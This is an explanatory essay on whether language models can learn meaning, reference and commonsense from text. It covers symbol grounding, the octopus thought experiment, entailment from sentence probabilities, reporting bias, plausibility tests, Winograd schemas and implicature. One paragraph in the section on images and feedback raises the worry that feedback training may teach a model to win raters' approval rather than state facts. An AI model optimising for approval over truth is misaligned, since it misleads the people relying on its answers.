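In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether a learner who knew no language at all could learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Looking up a word leads only to more words, and looking those up leads to still others. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reconstruct the argument roughly as follows:

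- A program that manipulates symbols has access only to the symbols and their relations to each other.
- A symbol has a meaning of its own, and not just one that human readers give it, only if something connects it to what it stands for.
- Relations among symbols don't provide that connection.

It follows that the program's symbols have no meaning of their own. Color words illustrate the argument. Kennington often asks university students what *red* means, and they answer with categories or wavelengths, although children learn the word by seeing red things.

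Harnad was criticizing programs with hand-written symbols, and hoped neural networks could help by linking the symbols to sensory input. A language model's vectors are less arbitrary than such symbols, because words used in similar ways get similar vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the problem remains, since each vector is still related only to other vectors. Readers could guess the meaning of *dorvel* because they already knew what umbrellas were.

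### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known version of the argument that meaning can't be learned from text alone in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on neighboring islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that knows no English but is brilliant at statistics taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders. It handles small talk well, but when a bear attacks the islander, who asks for help making a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer because it has never encountered a stick or a bear.

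The argument behind the story depends on how Bender and Koller define meaning. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that they take it to be the relation between linguistic expressions and the communicative intentions behind them. A corpus contains the expressions but not the intentions. If learning a relation requires access to both sides, a model trained only on a corpus cannot learn meaning.

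Bender and Koller also use the bear example to predict that such a learner will eventually reveal its lack of understanding, but this prediction has held up badly. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that the models of 2023 often gave plausible answers when asked how to build a coconut catapult, one of Bender and Koller's own test questions. Part of the reason is surely that language models are trained on far more than the two-person conversation the octopus overheard, including survival manuals.

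The remaining claim is that one side of the relation isn't enough. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, compare text to the movements of the moon. Physicists can build a theory of gravity from those movements because gravity produced them, and human concepts likewise produced the text. How much a learner could recover about those concepts from text is partly a mathematical question.

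### Learning a programming language from its tests

Bender and Koller made the same claim about code, arguing that a learner given only all the Java code on GitHub could never learn what the programs do when they run. Critics replied that programmers also write tests. Someone who writes "x = 3" and then "assert x == 3" expects the two sides to be equal, so assertions are evidence of which expressions have the same value. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) works out how much a perfect learner could learn about meaning from this evidence.

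The learner gets more information than any corpus would provide. It can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in any surrounding program, and the answer is always correct. After a finite number of questions, it must produce a summary of each expression's meaning. A second program, which cannot ask questions, must then decide from two summaries whether the expressions have the same value in a given context.

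This works if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic. This property is called strong transparency. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and checks whether each has the same value as the given expression. It stops at the first match and uses that string's position in the list as the expression's summary. The search always ends because the list eventually reaches the expression itself. The learner stops at 4 for both 2+2 and 3+1, so they get the same summary.

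Without transparency, the learner can fail. The counterexample is a family of small languages that differ only in a hidden number m, which may be infinite. Each program contains an ordinary number n and a function that returns True if n is less than m. If m is infinite, the function returns True every time the learner asks. The learner has to stop at some point, say after trying values of n up to 1,000, and a language with m = 1,001 would have given the same answers. The learner therefore produces the same summaries for both languages, although in the second the function returns False once n reaches 1,001. However many questions the learner asks, some finite m would give the same answers as an infinite one.

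The result is narrow because it requires correct answers in infinitely many contexts, with no errors allowed. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find m by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for a million values. Someone who could run the programs but not look up m would also be stuck, because each run tests just one value of n, so the learner's problem isn't quite a lack of contact with the world. Merrill and colleagues don't claim a proof for natural languages, but they expect those to be harder, since what a word like *that* refers to depends on the situation as well as the text.

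Transparency also matters for real networks. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) reports that models in the style of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, trained only on formulas from a strongly transparent logical language, could consistently evaluate and compare the formulas. Models trained on an otherwise identical language without this transparency did substantially worse.

### Reading entailment off sentence probabilities

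What people avoid saying is also evidence about meaning. Someone who has just said "I have two cats" is unlikely to add "I don't have a cat", which would be a contradiction, or "I have a cat", which would add nothing. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) set out to prove that such habits make it possible to work out which sentences entail which from a perfect language model's probabilities.

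The simplest version assumes that speakers choose at random between stopping and each of the sentences they believe. Suppose equal numbers of speakers believe that John has no cats, one cat, or two cats, and that the language has only three sentences.

| Speaker's belief | Sentences the speaker may say | Options, including stopping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no cats | "John has no cats" | 2 |
| one cat | "John has a cat" | 2 |
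| two cats | "John has a cat", "John has two cats" | 3 |

A text starts with "John has two cats" said twice with probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27. It starts with "John has two cats. John has a cat" with the same probability, because everyone who believes the first sentence believes the second. In the other direction the numbers differ. "John has a cat" comes twice in a row with probability 1/3 × (1/4 + 1/9) = 13/108, but "John has two cats" follows it with probability 4/108, because speakers who believe in one cat never say that. In general, x entails y exactly when

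p(x, y) = p(x, x)

where p(x, y) is the probability that a text starts with x followed by y. No speaker is more likely to say y after x than to repeat x, so the totals can match only if everyone who believes x also believes y.

People don't choose true sentences at random, so the main theorem uses speakers who weigh information against effort, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice. After saying x, such a speaker adds y with a probability proportional to

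exp(αI − c(y))

Here I is the information y gives the listener on top of x, c(y) is the effort of saying y, and α is the weight the speaker puts on being informative. If x entails y, then I is zero and only the effort matters. Stopping gives no information either, so the ratio of p(x, y) to p(x, stop) depends only on how much more effort y takes than stopping. Saying y twice is just as redundant and must give the same ratio. Hence the test for entailment:

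p(x, y) / p(x, stop) = p(y, y) / p(y, stop)

If saying y takes 3 units more effort than stopping, the right side is e⁻³, or about 0.05. The left side has the same value when x entails y. If y instead adds 2 units of information and α is 1, the left side rises to e⁻¹, or about 0.37.

The theorem assumes a model that has learned the probabilities perfectly, which counting sentences could never achieve. Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing four-word sentences by their frequencies takes about 10 billion training sentences, roughly what GPT-3 had. Ten-word sentences would take 10 million times as many. A real model has to generalize from less data, and training does little to improve its estimate of p(y, y), since people rarely say the same thing twice in a row. Still, in an artificial language with seven utterances, the test worked better than chance, even with a model that used only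 the previous two words.

### The test runs backwards on real text

*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using four general collections of sentence pairs that people had labeled for entailment. The test separated entailed pairs from the rest well above chance, but in the opposite direction from the one expected, because the left side of the equation exceeded the right by more for entailed pairs instead of by less. This reversal was clearest in the models that predicted ordinary text best. But on artificial sentences that tested *and* and *or*, the expected direction worked better.

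The likely cause is the assumption that people avoid redundancy. The researchers searched books, Wikipedia, news and reviews for places where five sentences entail the next one. Two classifiers found candidates, and the researchers removed the mistakes by hand. The share of such cases ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in one news collection. By a conservative estimate, the theorem's speakers would produce such a case less than once in 20,000 sentences. Many of the real cases were repetitions for emphasis, and many others were summaries or conclusions, such as a reviewer calling some oysters disappointing after listing what was wrong with them.

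Merrill and colleagues first considered whether speakers repeat themselves in case the listener missed something, but a version of the test that corrects for this still gave reversed results. They now suspect that people are more willing to state a conclusion after giving the reasons for it, because it then takes less effort to process. They can't yet explain why *and* and *or* behave differently. They also report an erratum to the 2022 theorem. The two sides can match when y nearly contradicts x, so a match doesn't guarantee entailment.

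The experiment supports the general claim that sentence probabilities contain information about entailment, but not the theory of how that information arises. Some of the effect may have little to do with entailment, because an entailed sentence usually shares its topic and many of its words with the text before it, and the baseline accounted only for length.

Even a perfect test for entailment would establish only relations between sentences. It could show that "Rex is a poodle" entails "Rex is a dog" without showing which animals are dogs.

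### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill think meaning consists mostly of relations. They defend conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept gets its meaning from how it interacts with other concepts. Their main example is *postage stamp*. A stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see, or exist only as an online record, and we would still recognize it as a stamp, because people pay for stamps to have letters delivered. Nobody has considered every possible stamp in advance, so the things the word refers to can't fix the concept. Other expressions, such as *perpetual motion machine*, have meaning but refer to nothing.

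On this view, the octopus partly understands *coconut*. It knows many of the word's connections but not others, such as those to a coconut's appearance, much as people once knew a lot about water without knowing that it was H₂O. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. They also conclude that people can tell what a model means only from how its internal states relate to each other, not from its training data or objective.

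Piantadosi and Hill's argument is strongest against the idea that reference determines meaning. It is weaker against Bender and Koller, who include intentions in their definition of meaning. On intentions, Piantadosi and Hill argue that a model's output expresses whatever its internal states represent, and they think large models probably plan ahead implicitly.

### Do hidden features undermine holism?

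On a related view, holism, words get their meanings partly from their relations to other words in the language. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that holists have no sound way to compare meanings across two systems, since words that are close in one space may be far apart in another. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, replies that two spaces represent a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbors in both, regardless of its coordinates. On this account, the spaces can be compared even if one has 300 dimensions and the other 3,000.

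Recent work on the internal workings of language models suggests a rival account. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors by adding up a few directions, called features, from a very large set. Many features respond to something recognizable. Researchers found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude, and strengthening it made the model write about little else. Perhaps *king* means what it does because its vector contains features such as male, royal and leader, and its neighbors are irrelevant.

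Grindrod doubts that features are the building blocks of meaning. Someone could cut printed copies of every English word into strips and rebuild the words from them, but this would reveal nothing about what the words mean. The features found in practice also don't look like basic units of meaning. When one small model processed *growing* in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, four features were noticeably active. One of them responds to forms of the word *grow* and another to the ending *-ing*, so these two do little to break down the word's meaning. Autoencoders with more features learn ones that are even less like basic meanings, because their training favors using few features at a time. They may learn a single feature for "blue square" instead of separate ones for *blue* and *square*, or a feature for women's names other than Lily.

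Grindrod prefers to add features to the network as items alongside the words. The features would then have to be countable, but directions in a space are not, because a third direction always lies between any two. Grindrod answers that we shouldn't expect anything meaningful halfway between a feature for salt and one for air conditioning. This answer rests on intuition rather than measurement, although the weekday circle in Llama 3.1 fits it, since the gaps between the seven days are empty.

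### Color, space and the limits of structure

Holists and their opponents can agree that text-trained models learn a structure. Several experiments suggest that this structure matches that of things the models have never perceived. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that the arrangement of color words in such models resembles the arrangement of colors in CIELAB, a color space in which the distance between two colors reflects how different they look to people.

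Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick went further in 2022 by asking models to apply what they had learned. They showed GPT-3 some color names with their RGB codes, which specify amounts of red, green and blue, then asked for the codes of other colors. They also gave it small text grids in which one character's position illustrated a direction, such as *left* or *northeast*. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that GPT-3 did well on the colors and, after a few examples, could handle new grids and new directions, even when the experimenters had rotated the whole grid world, while smaller models could not. A later study compared 12 text-only language models with 14 models trained only on images and found that a simple linear map could link their representation spaces, with a better match for larger models.

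The relations between words in a text are not enough to determine what the words refer to. Suppose a text states only that *east* comes after *north* going clockwise, followed by *south* and *west*, and that *north* is opposite *south*. If *north* meant east, *east* meant south, and so on around the compass, every statement would still be true. Adding that the sun rises in the east helps, but then something has to settle what *sun* refers to. The mathematician Max Newman raised the general problem in 1928. Any network of words can be made to match the structure of any equally large collection of objects by pairing words with objects at random and calling two objects related whenever their words are. A match therefore means little unless something other than structure picks out the right objects and relations.

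Patel and Pavlick's rotated grids show that text might need only a little added to it to connect words to the world. GPT-3 needed only a few examples to match direction words to a rotated grid, as we would expect if text had already supplied the relations between the words and only their alignment with the grid was missing. Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow an exception for logical words such as *and* and *or*. These words don't stand for anything in the world, so their relations to other expressions may be all the meaning they have.

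### Borrowed reference

Words learned from text alone might get their connection to the world from other speakers. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The tracks aren't about anyone. They then imagine that Luke, a student who has read only that sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, texts it to a friend. Luke's message is a false claim about Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this. So *Peano* refers to Peano when Luke uses it, even though his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better.

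Externalist philosophers such as Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explain such cases by a word's history. Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name traces back to the man. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to beeches with *beech*, because they rely on others who can. If reference depends on history, the symbol grounding argument starts from a mistake, because a language model's input consists of words that already have such histories, whether or not the model can trace them.

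Mandelkern and Linzen present this as a reply to one argument, not as a proof that models refer. Such a proof would still have to show that a model belongs to the community in the relevant sense, and a critic may say that belonging requires intending to use the word as others do. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) presses this objection while accepting externalism. A speaker can intend to refer to someone without knowing anything about that person, so Luke's ignorance doesn't show that intentions are unnecessary.

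The reply also has a drawback, because it makes reference too easy to indicate much ability. A gardener who can't tell elms from beeches refers to both successfully, but may cut down a beech when asked to remove an elm.

### Which connection matters?

People use "grounding" for different things, and Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five of them.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects *dog* to |
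| --- | --- |
| Sensorimotor | stored sights, sounds and movements |
| Relational | other words, such as *pet* and *furry* |
| Communicative | the understanding that two speakers reach in a conversation |
| Epistemic | facts in a knowledge base |
| Referential | dogs |

They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, because the other kinds of grounding, including Harnad's own remedy of sensory input, connect one representation to another. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict how the recordings continue. Such a network would contain far more information than a language model about how the world is organized, but it too would only have processed recordings.

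Most philosophers of cognitive science think an internal state can refer to something only if a causal connection between the two carries information, and a history of learning or selection has given the state a function. For example, some brain cells have the function of detecting edges in what we see, because evolution selected them for it. This function makes it an error for a cell to fire when there is no edge.

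Language models plausibly have the causal connection indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and can talk about it only because others have passed on what they know, and a model's training text is a further link in that chain. The job is harder to find, because a model that learns only to predict the next token succeeds whenever it matches the text, even if the text repeats a common falsehood.

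### Images and feedback

Hardly any leading system of late 2026 learns from text alone, so the premise that models are trained only on form no longer applies to them. Images help with the problem of alignment because a captioned photograph of a beech links the word to an image that a beech caused. A modest number of such links could settle which of the many possible matches between words and things is right. Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless consider images neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, because a model can process pictures without having the function of representing anything about their subjects correctly.

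They see training on human feedback as a better candidate. When raters reward truthful answers, the model acquires the function of stating facts, so a false answer fails by a standard outside the text. In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) objects that such training mainly controls the output and leaves the internal representations, and with them the core semantic abilities, largely unchanged. Both could be right, since feedback might change what counts as an error without changing the representations much.

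A more serious worry is that raters reward what looks true to them. The model's job may then become winning approval, which differs from stating facts whenever the raters are mistaken. Feedback from results avoids some of this problem. If training rewards a model only when the program it writes runs and passes its tests, the reward doesn't depend on a rater's opinion. Bender and Koller's imagined learner lacked this feedback, since it could read code but never run it.

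Bender and Koller defined meaning by communicative intentions, though, and neither photographs nor test results show what a speaker wants. Conversation comes closer to showing this. If a user writes "no, I meant the other file", the correction is evidence of what the user intended and how the model misread it. The octopus could also have had such evidence once it began to answer the islander, if it had learned from the replies.

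## How can a model learn facts that people rarely state?

Some unstated expectations are shared background facts, such as that soup freezes solid in the freezer. These are in one respect the easiest to learn, because they don't depend on what a particular speaker wants. But text can omit such a fact or suggest the opposite.

### What people bother to write

Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme measured it in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) by counting phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006.

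| More common in life | Count | Less common in life | Count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "breathed" | 725,034 | "murdered" | 2,843,529 |
| "was on time" | 23,997 | "was late" | 368,922 |
| "lost the race" | 10,430 | "won the race" | 66,011 |
| motorcycle crash or accident | 269,158 | plane crash or accident | 603,933 |

In 2006, the United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, so a reader who took the last row literally would be wrong by a factor of more than 2,000.

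Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias partly to Grice's principle that speakers should say as much as the listener needs and no more. People mention that a pencil is blue or that a man has one leg, but usually not that a pencil is yellow or that a man has two legs. What people mention also depends on what interests them. Writers often mention brown hair although it is very common, and they rarely mention a scratch on someone's arm although most arms don't have one. The bias also differs between a sports page and an encyclopedia, so no single correction would remove it.

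Relying only on recorded facts can produce strange conclusions. Cyc, a large hand-built database of common knowledge, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people it had on record from that time were.

### An expected fact and an expected word

The surprisal of a word is minus the logarithm of its probability in its context:

surprisal(w) = −log p(w | context)

A word that is certain to come next has a surprisal of 0, and a word with a probability of 1 in 20 has a surprisal of 3.00. Psychologists use the measure because people usually take longer to read words with higher surprisal, as Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026) explain in *Unpredictable But Expected*.

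The most likely fact about something can differ from the word most likely to appear in writing about it. In an invented example, people write about 1,000 sheep, of which 950 are white and 50 are black. They mention the color of 2% of the white sheep and 60% of the black ones.

| | *white* | *black* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sheep of this color | 950 | 50 |
| Times a writer mentions the color | 19 | 30 |
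| Surprisal as the color of a sheep | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Surprisal as the word in "a ___ sheep", if a color comes next | 0.95 | 0.49 |

Anyone would expect a sheep in a field to be white, yet *black* is the more likely word in text. (The idiom "black sheep", meaning a disreputable relative, would raise the real count of *black* further.) Each count in the second row is the number of sheep multiplied by the chance that a writer mentions the color. Dividing by that chance would recover the number of sheep of each color, but writers don't report how often they leave a color out.

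A model that predicts *black* in "a ___ sheep" is doing what it was trained to do, which is to predict words. The same model shows background knowledge if it predicts *white* after "Most sheep are", where the correct word is the usual color.

### From small models to large ones

Early language models often failed such tests. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) compared the scores that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 gave to verbs such as *breathe*, *eat* and *die* with how often people do these things in a lifetime. The models gave some weight to every action, including ones missing from counts of phrases in text, but their estimates were further from reality overall than the counts. On a measure of mismatch where 0 is perfect, the counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 3.77. BERT's most likely word after "The person is" was *killed*. Shwartz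 and Choi suspect this is because Wikipedia, part of BERT's training text, has too many articles about dead people.

Color allows a cleaner test because people can give the right answer. In Google Books, "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana". Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked people how often 521 objects come in each of 11 colors. People largely agreed on one color for 198 of them, such as carrots and spinach. Writers named a color for these objects in only 5.6% of mentions, compared with 20.3% for objects such as shirts and cars, which come in any color. The models of the time did no better on the one-color objects than a program that picked the color most often written before the noun.

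In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with much larger models and put five worked examples before each question.

| | Right color for one-color objects |
| --- | --- |
| Google Books counts | 43.9% |
| RoBERTa (large) | 42.9% |
| GPT-2 (XL) | 40.4% |
| GPT-3, about 7 billion parameters | 53.5% |
| GPT-3, about 175 billion | 82.3% |
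| PaLM, 8 billion | 53.0% |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 73.2% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 80.8% |

The examples helped, but the largest GPT-3 got 71.2% even without them. The researchers examined ten errors by the largest PaLM and found only one clear mistake, a red picnic basket. The larger PaLM models agreed more with people and slightly less with Google Books, so they were not simply memorizing which color precedes which noun.

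How they did it is less clear. Google Books was not the models' training text, and the counts included only colors directly before a noun. A model might have learned from longer passages, or from what people write after *most*, a word used in the prompt. In earlier work on smaller models, size alone had not helped. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) reports that training on images helped, but even the models trained on images matched Wikipedia's colors better than people's.

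### When readers expect something unusual

To understand the sheep example, a reader has to know both what is typical and when a writer is likely to mention something untypical. Liu, Oh and Demberg tested the second kind of knowledge with stories in which Mary digs a hole with either a shovel or a fork. When the story introduces Mary as a surprising person, people read the fork version more easily by the end of the sentence, because they were expecting something worth telling.

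The researchers measured surprisal in nine Llama and Qwen models. *Fork* was more probable when the story called Mary surprising than when it called her boring, but *shovel* was still more probable than *fork*. This is a harsh test of next-word prediction because a reader who expects an odd tool has no reason to expect a fork in particular. A model has to divide the probability among forks, spoons and everything else Mary might use. When the models completed the sentences themselves, their answers were more varied in the surprising stories.

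Models that reason before answering did better. When GPT-5 and two Qwen models rated from 0 to 100 how much they expected each tool, they rated the fork highest, but only if the story said outright that Mary was surprising. Subtler cues worked less well. When a sentence begins "What she was digging the hole with was", most readers infer that the tool is noteworthy. But in 88% of the reasoning summaries for such sentences, the models concluded that the unusual tool didn't fit. Liu, Oh and Demberg argue that a model of human expectations needs both the probability of a thing and the probability that a speaker would mention it.

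### Traces of unstated facts

A fact that nobody states still affects what people say. Gordon and Van Durme list several kinds of sentence that indirectly reveal such facts.

| What someone writes | What the writer takes for granted |
| --- | --- |
| "Both my legs hurt." | People normally have two legs. |
| "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break." | A dropped glass often breaks. |
| "I hadn't slept in days." | People sleep at least once a day. |
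| "The tree had no branches." | Trees usually have branches. |

A model can also learn from what writers leave out. Writers who call someone a Canadian seldom add that the person was born in Canada, but they do write "an Egyptian-born Canadian". A model that has learned this pattern can infer that a Canadian was probably born in Canada if the text mentions no other birthplace.

People write about thawing soup for lunch, about a jar that cracked in the freezer, and about forgetting to take dinner out in the morning. A model can predict all of these sentences more easily if it represents frozen soup as solid. Training to predict text therefore favors that representation even if nobody states in the corpus that soup freezes, much as the months kept their circular order after researchers erased the months' co-occurrences with each other.

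Small models did not use this evidence very well. Shwartz and Choi gave them questions such as whether a girl who finds a bug in her cereal will lose her appetite or pour milk in the bowl. GPT-2 XL chose the right outcome 61% of the time, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 55%. The researchers then let it also score sentences with a failed expectation, such as "Yet, somehow she did not lose her appetite". A model that handled *yet* correctly should have rated this as more natural than the same sentence about milk, but accuracy fell to 60%. In one case, a model rated it plausible that a cook ran out of onions and yet, for some reason, his eyes did not water. It had linked onions to watering eyes and ignored the *not*.

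Filling gaps by similarity also has limits. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) points out that what is plausible for a category may not be plausible for its members, and vice versa. A person can give birth but a man can't, and a baby fits inside a shoebox but people in general don't. A model that transferred facts between words with similar vectors would get these cases wrong.

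### Impossible events and unlikely ones

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested how well models capture who does what to whom. They took plausible sentences and swapped the participants. Some swaps produced impossible events, such as "The laptop bought the teacher", and others produced merely unlikely ones, such as "The boy tutored the nanny". A model passed if it gave the plausible version the higher probability, which for models that process text from left to right means the lower total surprisal. Both versions contain the same words, so word frequency can't determine which one scores higher.

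| | Possible or impossible (128 pairs) | Likely or unlikely (129 pairs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| MPT (2023) | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| GPT-J | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| GPT-2 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| RoBERTa | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| BERT | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Static vectors, typical objects | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| PPMI between verb, subject and object | 0.66 | about chance |

The method in the second-to-last row averages the static vectors of the words that usually fill the object position, then measures how close the actual object's vector is to that average.

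The language models clearly beat the older methods and nearly matched people on impossible events. A laptop can't buy anything because buying requires a living buyer, and text contains thousands of examples of what living things do and laptops don't. Unlikely events are harder. Both nannies and boys can tutor, so a model needs information about how often each happens, and reporting bias distorts those frequencies in text. Only two of the five models preferred "The principal scolded the child" to the reverse, perhaps because a child scolding a principal makes a better story. The models also trailed people on sentences that didn't involve two people. On comparisons such as an actor winning an award versus an actor winning a battle, Kauf and colleagues found that the models averaged 0.89 and people scored 0.99.

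Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, found the same gap in 35 models trained only to predict text, including newer ones such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2. They then made the test harder by comparing unlikely sentences with impossible ones that contained more closely related words. For example, a car could be given a parking ticket by an explorer, though it would be odd, but not by a brake, even though *brake* is much more closely related to *car*. Every model preferred the impossible sentence in at least half of these pairs, and larger models did no better. In the Pythia family, accuracy on the other comparisons rose during training, but accuracy on these pairs never rose above chance.

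This doesn't show that the models lack the knowledge, because a sentence's probability also reflects word frequency, topic and style. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, examined the models' internal vectors instead. They used sets of sentences, such as one about chilling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (inconceivable). For each pair of categories, they took a sentence from each, subtracted one's vector at the final period from the other's, and averaged the differences over many such sentence pairs. This gave a direction, like the line from *small* to *large* in semantic projection, and they sorted new sentences by their position along it.

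In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions separated the categories at least as well as sentence probability did, even on pairs with misleading word associations. They also matched people's uncertainty about which category fit. For example, 5% of people called cleaning a cloud possible. For Gemma 2 9B, the estimate based on the directions was 9%, compared with 57% for the estimate based on sentence probability. The distinction between improbable and impossible was the last to appear as models grew or trained for longer. Lepori and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence that the directions affect what the models write.

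Asking a strong model directly gives better results than comparing probabilities. In *STRIVE*, Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026) had models and eight psycholinguistics students grade the plausibility of events on four levels. A goalie catching a soccer ball by hand on the field is clearly plausible, a referee somewhat plausible, a hockey player somewhat implausible and a ballerina clearly implausible. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other, while four other models agreed with them less. But the best model graded only 57% of the somewhat implausible events correctly. People also disagreed most about events near the boundary between plausible and implausible, so some of these errors come from the vagueness of the question rather than missing knowledge.

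### The trophy and the suitcase

A method that relies only on which words go together cannot answer some questions. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", *it* refers to the trophy. Replacing *big* with *small* makes *it* refer to the suitcase. To work this out, the reader needs to know that a thing must be smaller than its container, which is too obvious for most people to write down. In 2012, Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed a test made of such pairs, the Winograd Schema Challenge, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd.

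Suppose a program adds up how strongly each noun's vector is associated with the other words and picks the noun with the higher total. *Big* and *small* have similar vectors, so swapping them will often leave the program's answer unchanged, and swapping the nouns as well makes the failure certain.

| Sentence | What *it* refers to |
| --- | --- |
| The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big. | trophy |
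| The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too small. | suitcase |
| The suitcase does not fit in the trophy because it is too big. | suitcase |
| The suitcase does not fit in the trophy because it is too small. | trophy |

The two sentences with *big* contain the same words, so the program must give the same answer to both, and one answer will be wrong. The same is true of the two with *small*. The program therefore gets exactly two of the four right, the score expected from guessing, however good its vectors are. Kauf and colleagues' swapped sentences pose a similar problem. The static-vector method did only slightly better than chance at telling likely events from unlikely ones, although it had information about which noun was the subject.

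A transformer can use word order, so this argument doesn't apply to it. *WinoWhat* (2025), a collection of reworded schemas, reports that large pretrained models were scoring over 90% on the original challenge by 2019. Much of that success may have come from flaws in the test. Its designers wanted items that nobody could solve from word statistics, but some items don't meet this condition. An invented example is "The surgeon called the plumber because he knew how to fix pipes", which a model can solve by associating *plumber* with *pipes*. Models also did worse when researchers changed the tense or replaced a word with a synonym, even though these changes don't affect the answer. Kauf and colleagues cite two studies from 2021 in which models with high scores on tests of world knowledge fell to chance once researchers controlled for simple co-occurrence.

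Newer models may also have seen the test answers during training. Reddy M (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, checked 513 questions from MMLU, a popular set of exam questions, and flagged 13.8% as likely to have been in training data. The Winograd schemas are older than MMLU, and the trophy sentence is a common example in writing about AI, so a model could answer it from memory.

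The failures in the 2021 studies are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, and a high score on the original sentences is hardly better evidence. A fairer test would use new objects in sets of four, like the table above, and count a set only if all four answers are right. Guessing would succeed on average once in 16 sets, and a program that relied only on word association would never succeed.

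## Can language models work out what a speaker implies?

An implicature depends on the speaker and the occasion, unlike a shared background fact. "The chairs are comfortable" implies a criticism of the food when someone has asked whether the restaurant is good, but it is good news when the question was about someone's bad back.

The best models of 2026 correctly interpret most implied meanings in short written scenarios, and one did better than a small group of native speakers on dialogue from a television comedy. Models have done worse on recorded phone calls, and many give literal answers where most people would not.

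### Grice's maxims

Paul Grice explained implicature by starting from the observation that conversation is usually cooperative. Speakers generally try to contribute what the conversation needs at that point, and hearers rely on this. Grice called this the cooperative principle and spelled it out in four groups of maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the conversation requires, and no more.
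- Quality: try to tell the truth, and don't assert things without enough evidence.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

In one of Grice's examples, a driver is low on gas and a passerby mentions a station around the corner. The passerby doesn't say that the station is open. But pointing out a closed station would be irrelevant, so the driver infers that, as far as the passerby knows, it is open.

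The maxims can also conflict, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* points out. A speaker who doesn't know the full answer has to choose between giving too little information (Quantity) and guessing (Quality). Grice called it flouting when a speaker breaks a maxim so openly that the hearer looks for a reason. Someone who steps out into a storm and remarks on the lovely weather flouts Quality, and the hearer concludes that the speaker means the opposite.

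### Entailment, presupposition and implicature

Suppose someone asks whether any cake is left and is told, "Priya's brother was here this morning." A listener can learn at least three things from this answer, and they are affected differently when the speaker negates the sentence or tries to take something back.

| What the listener learns | Relation to the sentence | If the speaker had said "Priya's brother wasn't here this morning" | If the speaker goes on to deny it |
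| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody was here this morning | entailment | no longer follows | contradiction |
| Priya has a brother | presupposition | still follows | contradiction |
| The cake is probably gone | implicature | no longer follows | no contradiction ("but he didn't touch the cake") |

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes its hallmark as projection, which means that the presupposition survives when the sentence is negated or put after *if*. "It's the knave that stole the tarts" and "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts" both take for granted that somebody stole the tarts. An implicature, by contrast, can be cancelled without contradiction because it isn't part of the sentence's literal meaning.

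Some implicatures come with a particular word in most contexts. "Some students passed" usually suggests that not all of them did. Others arise only in a particular conversation. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "I wore gloves", which implies "no" in reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?"

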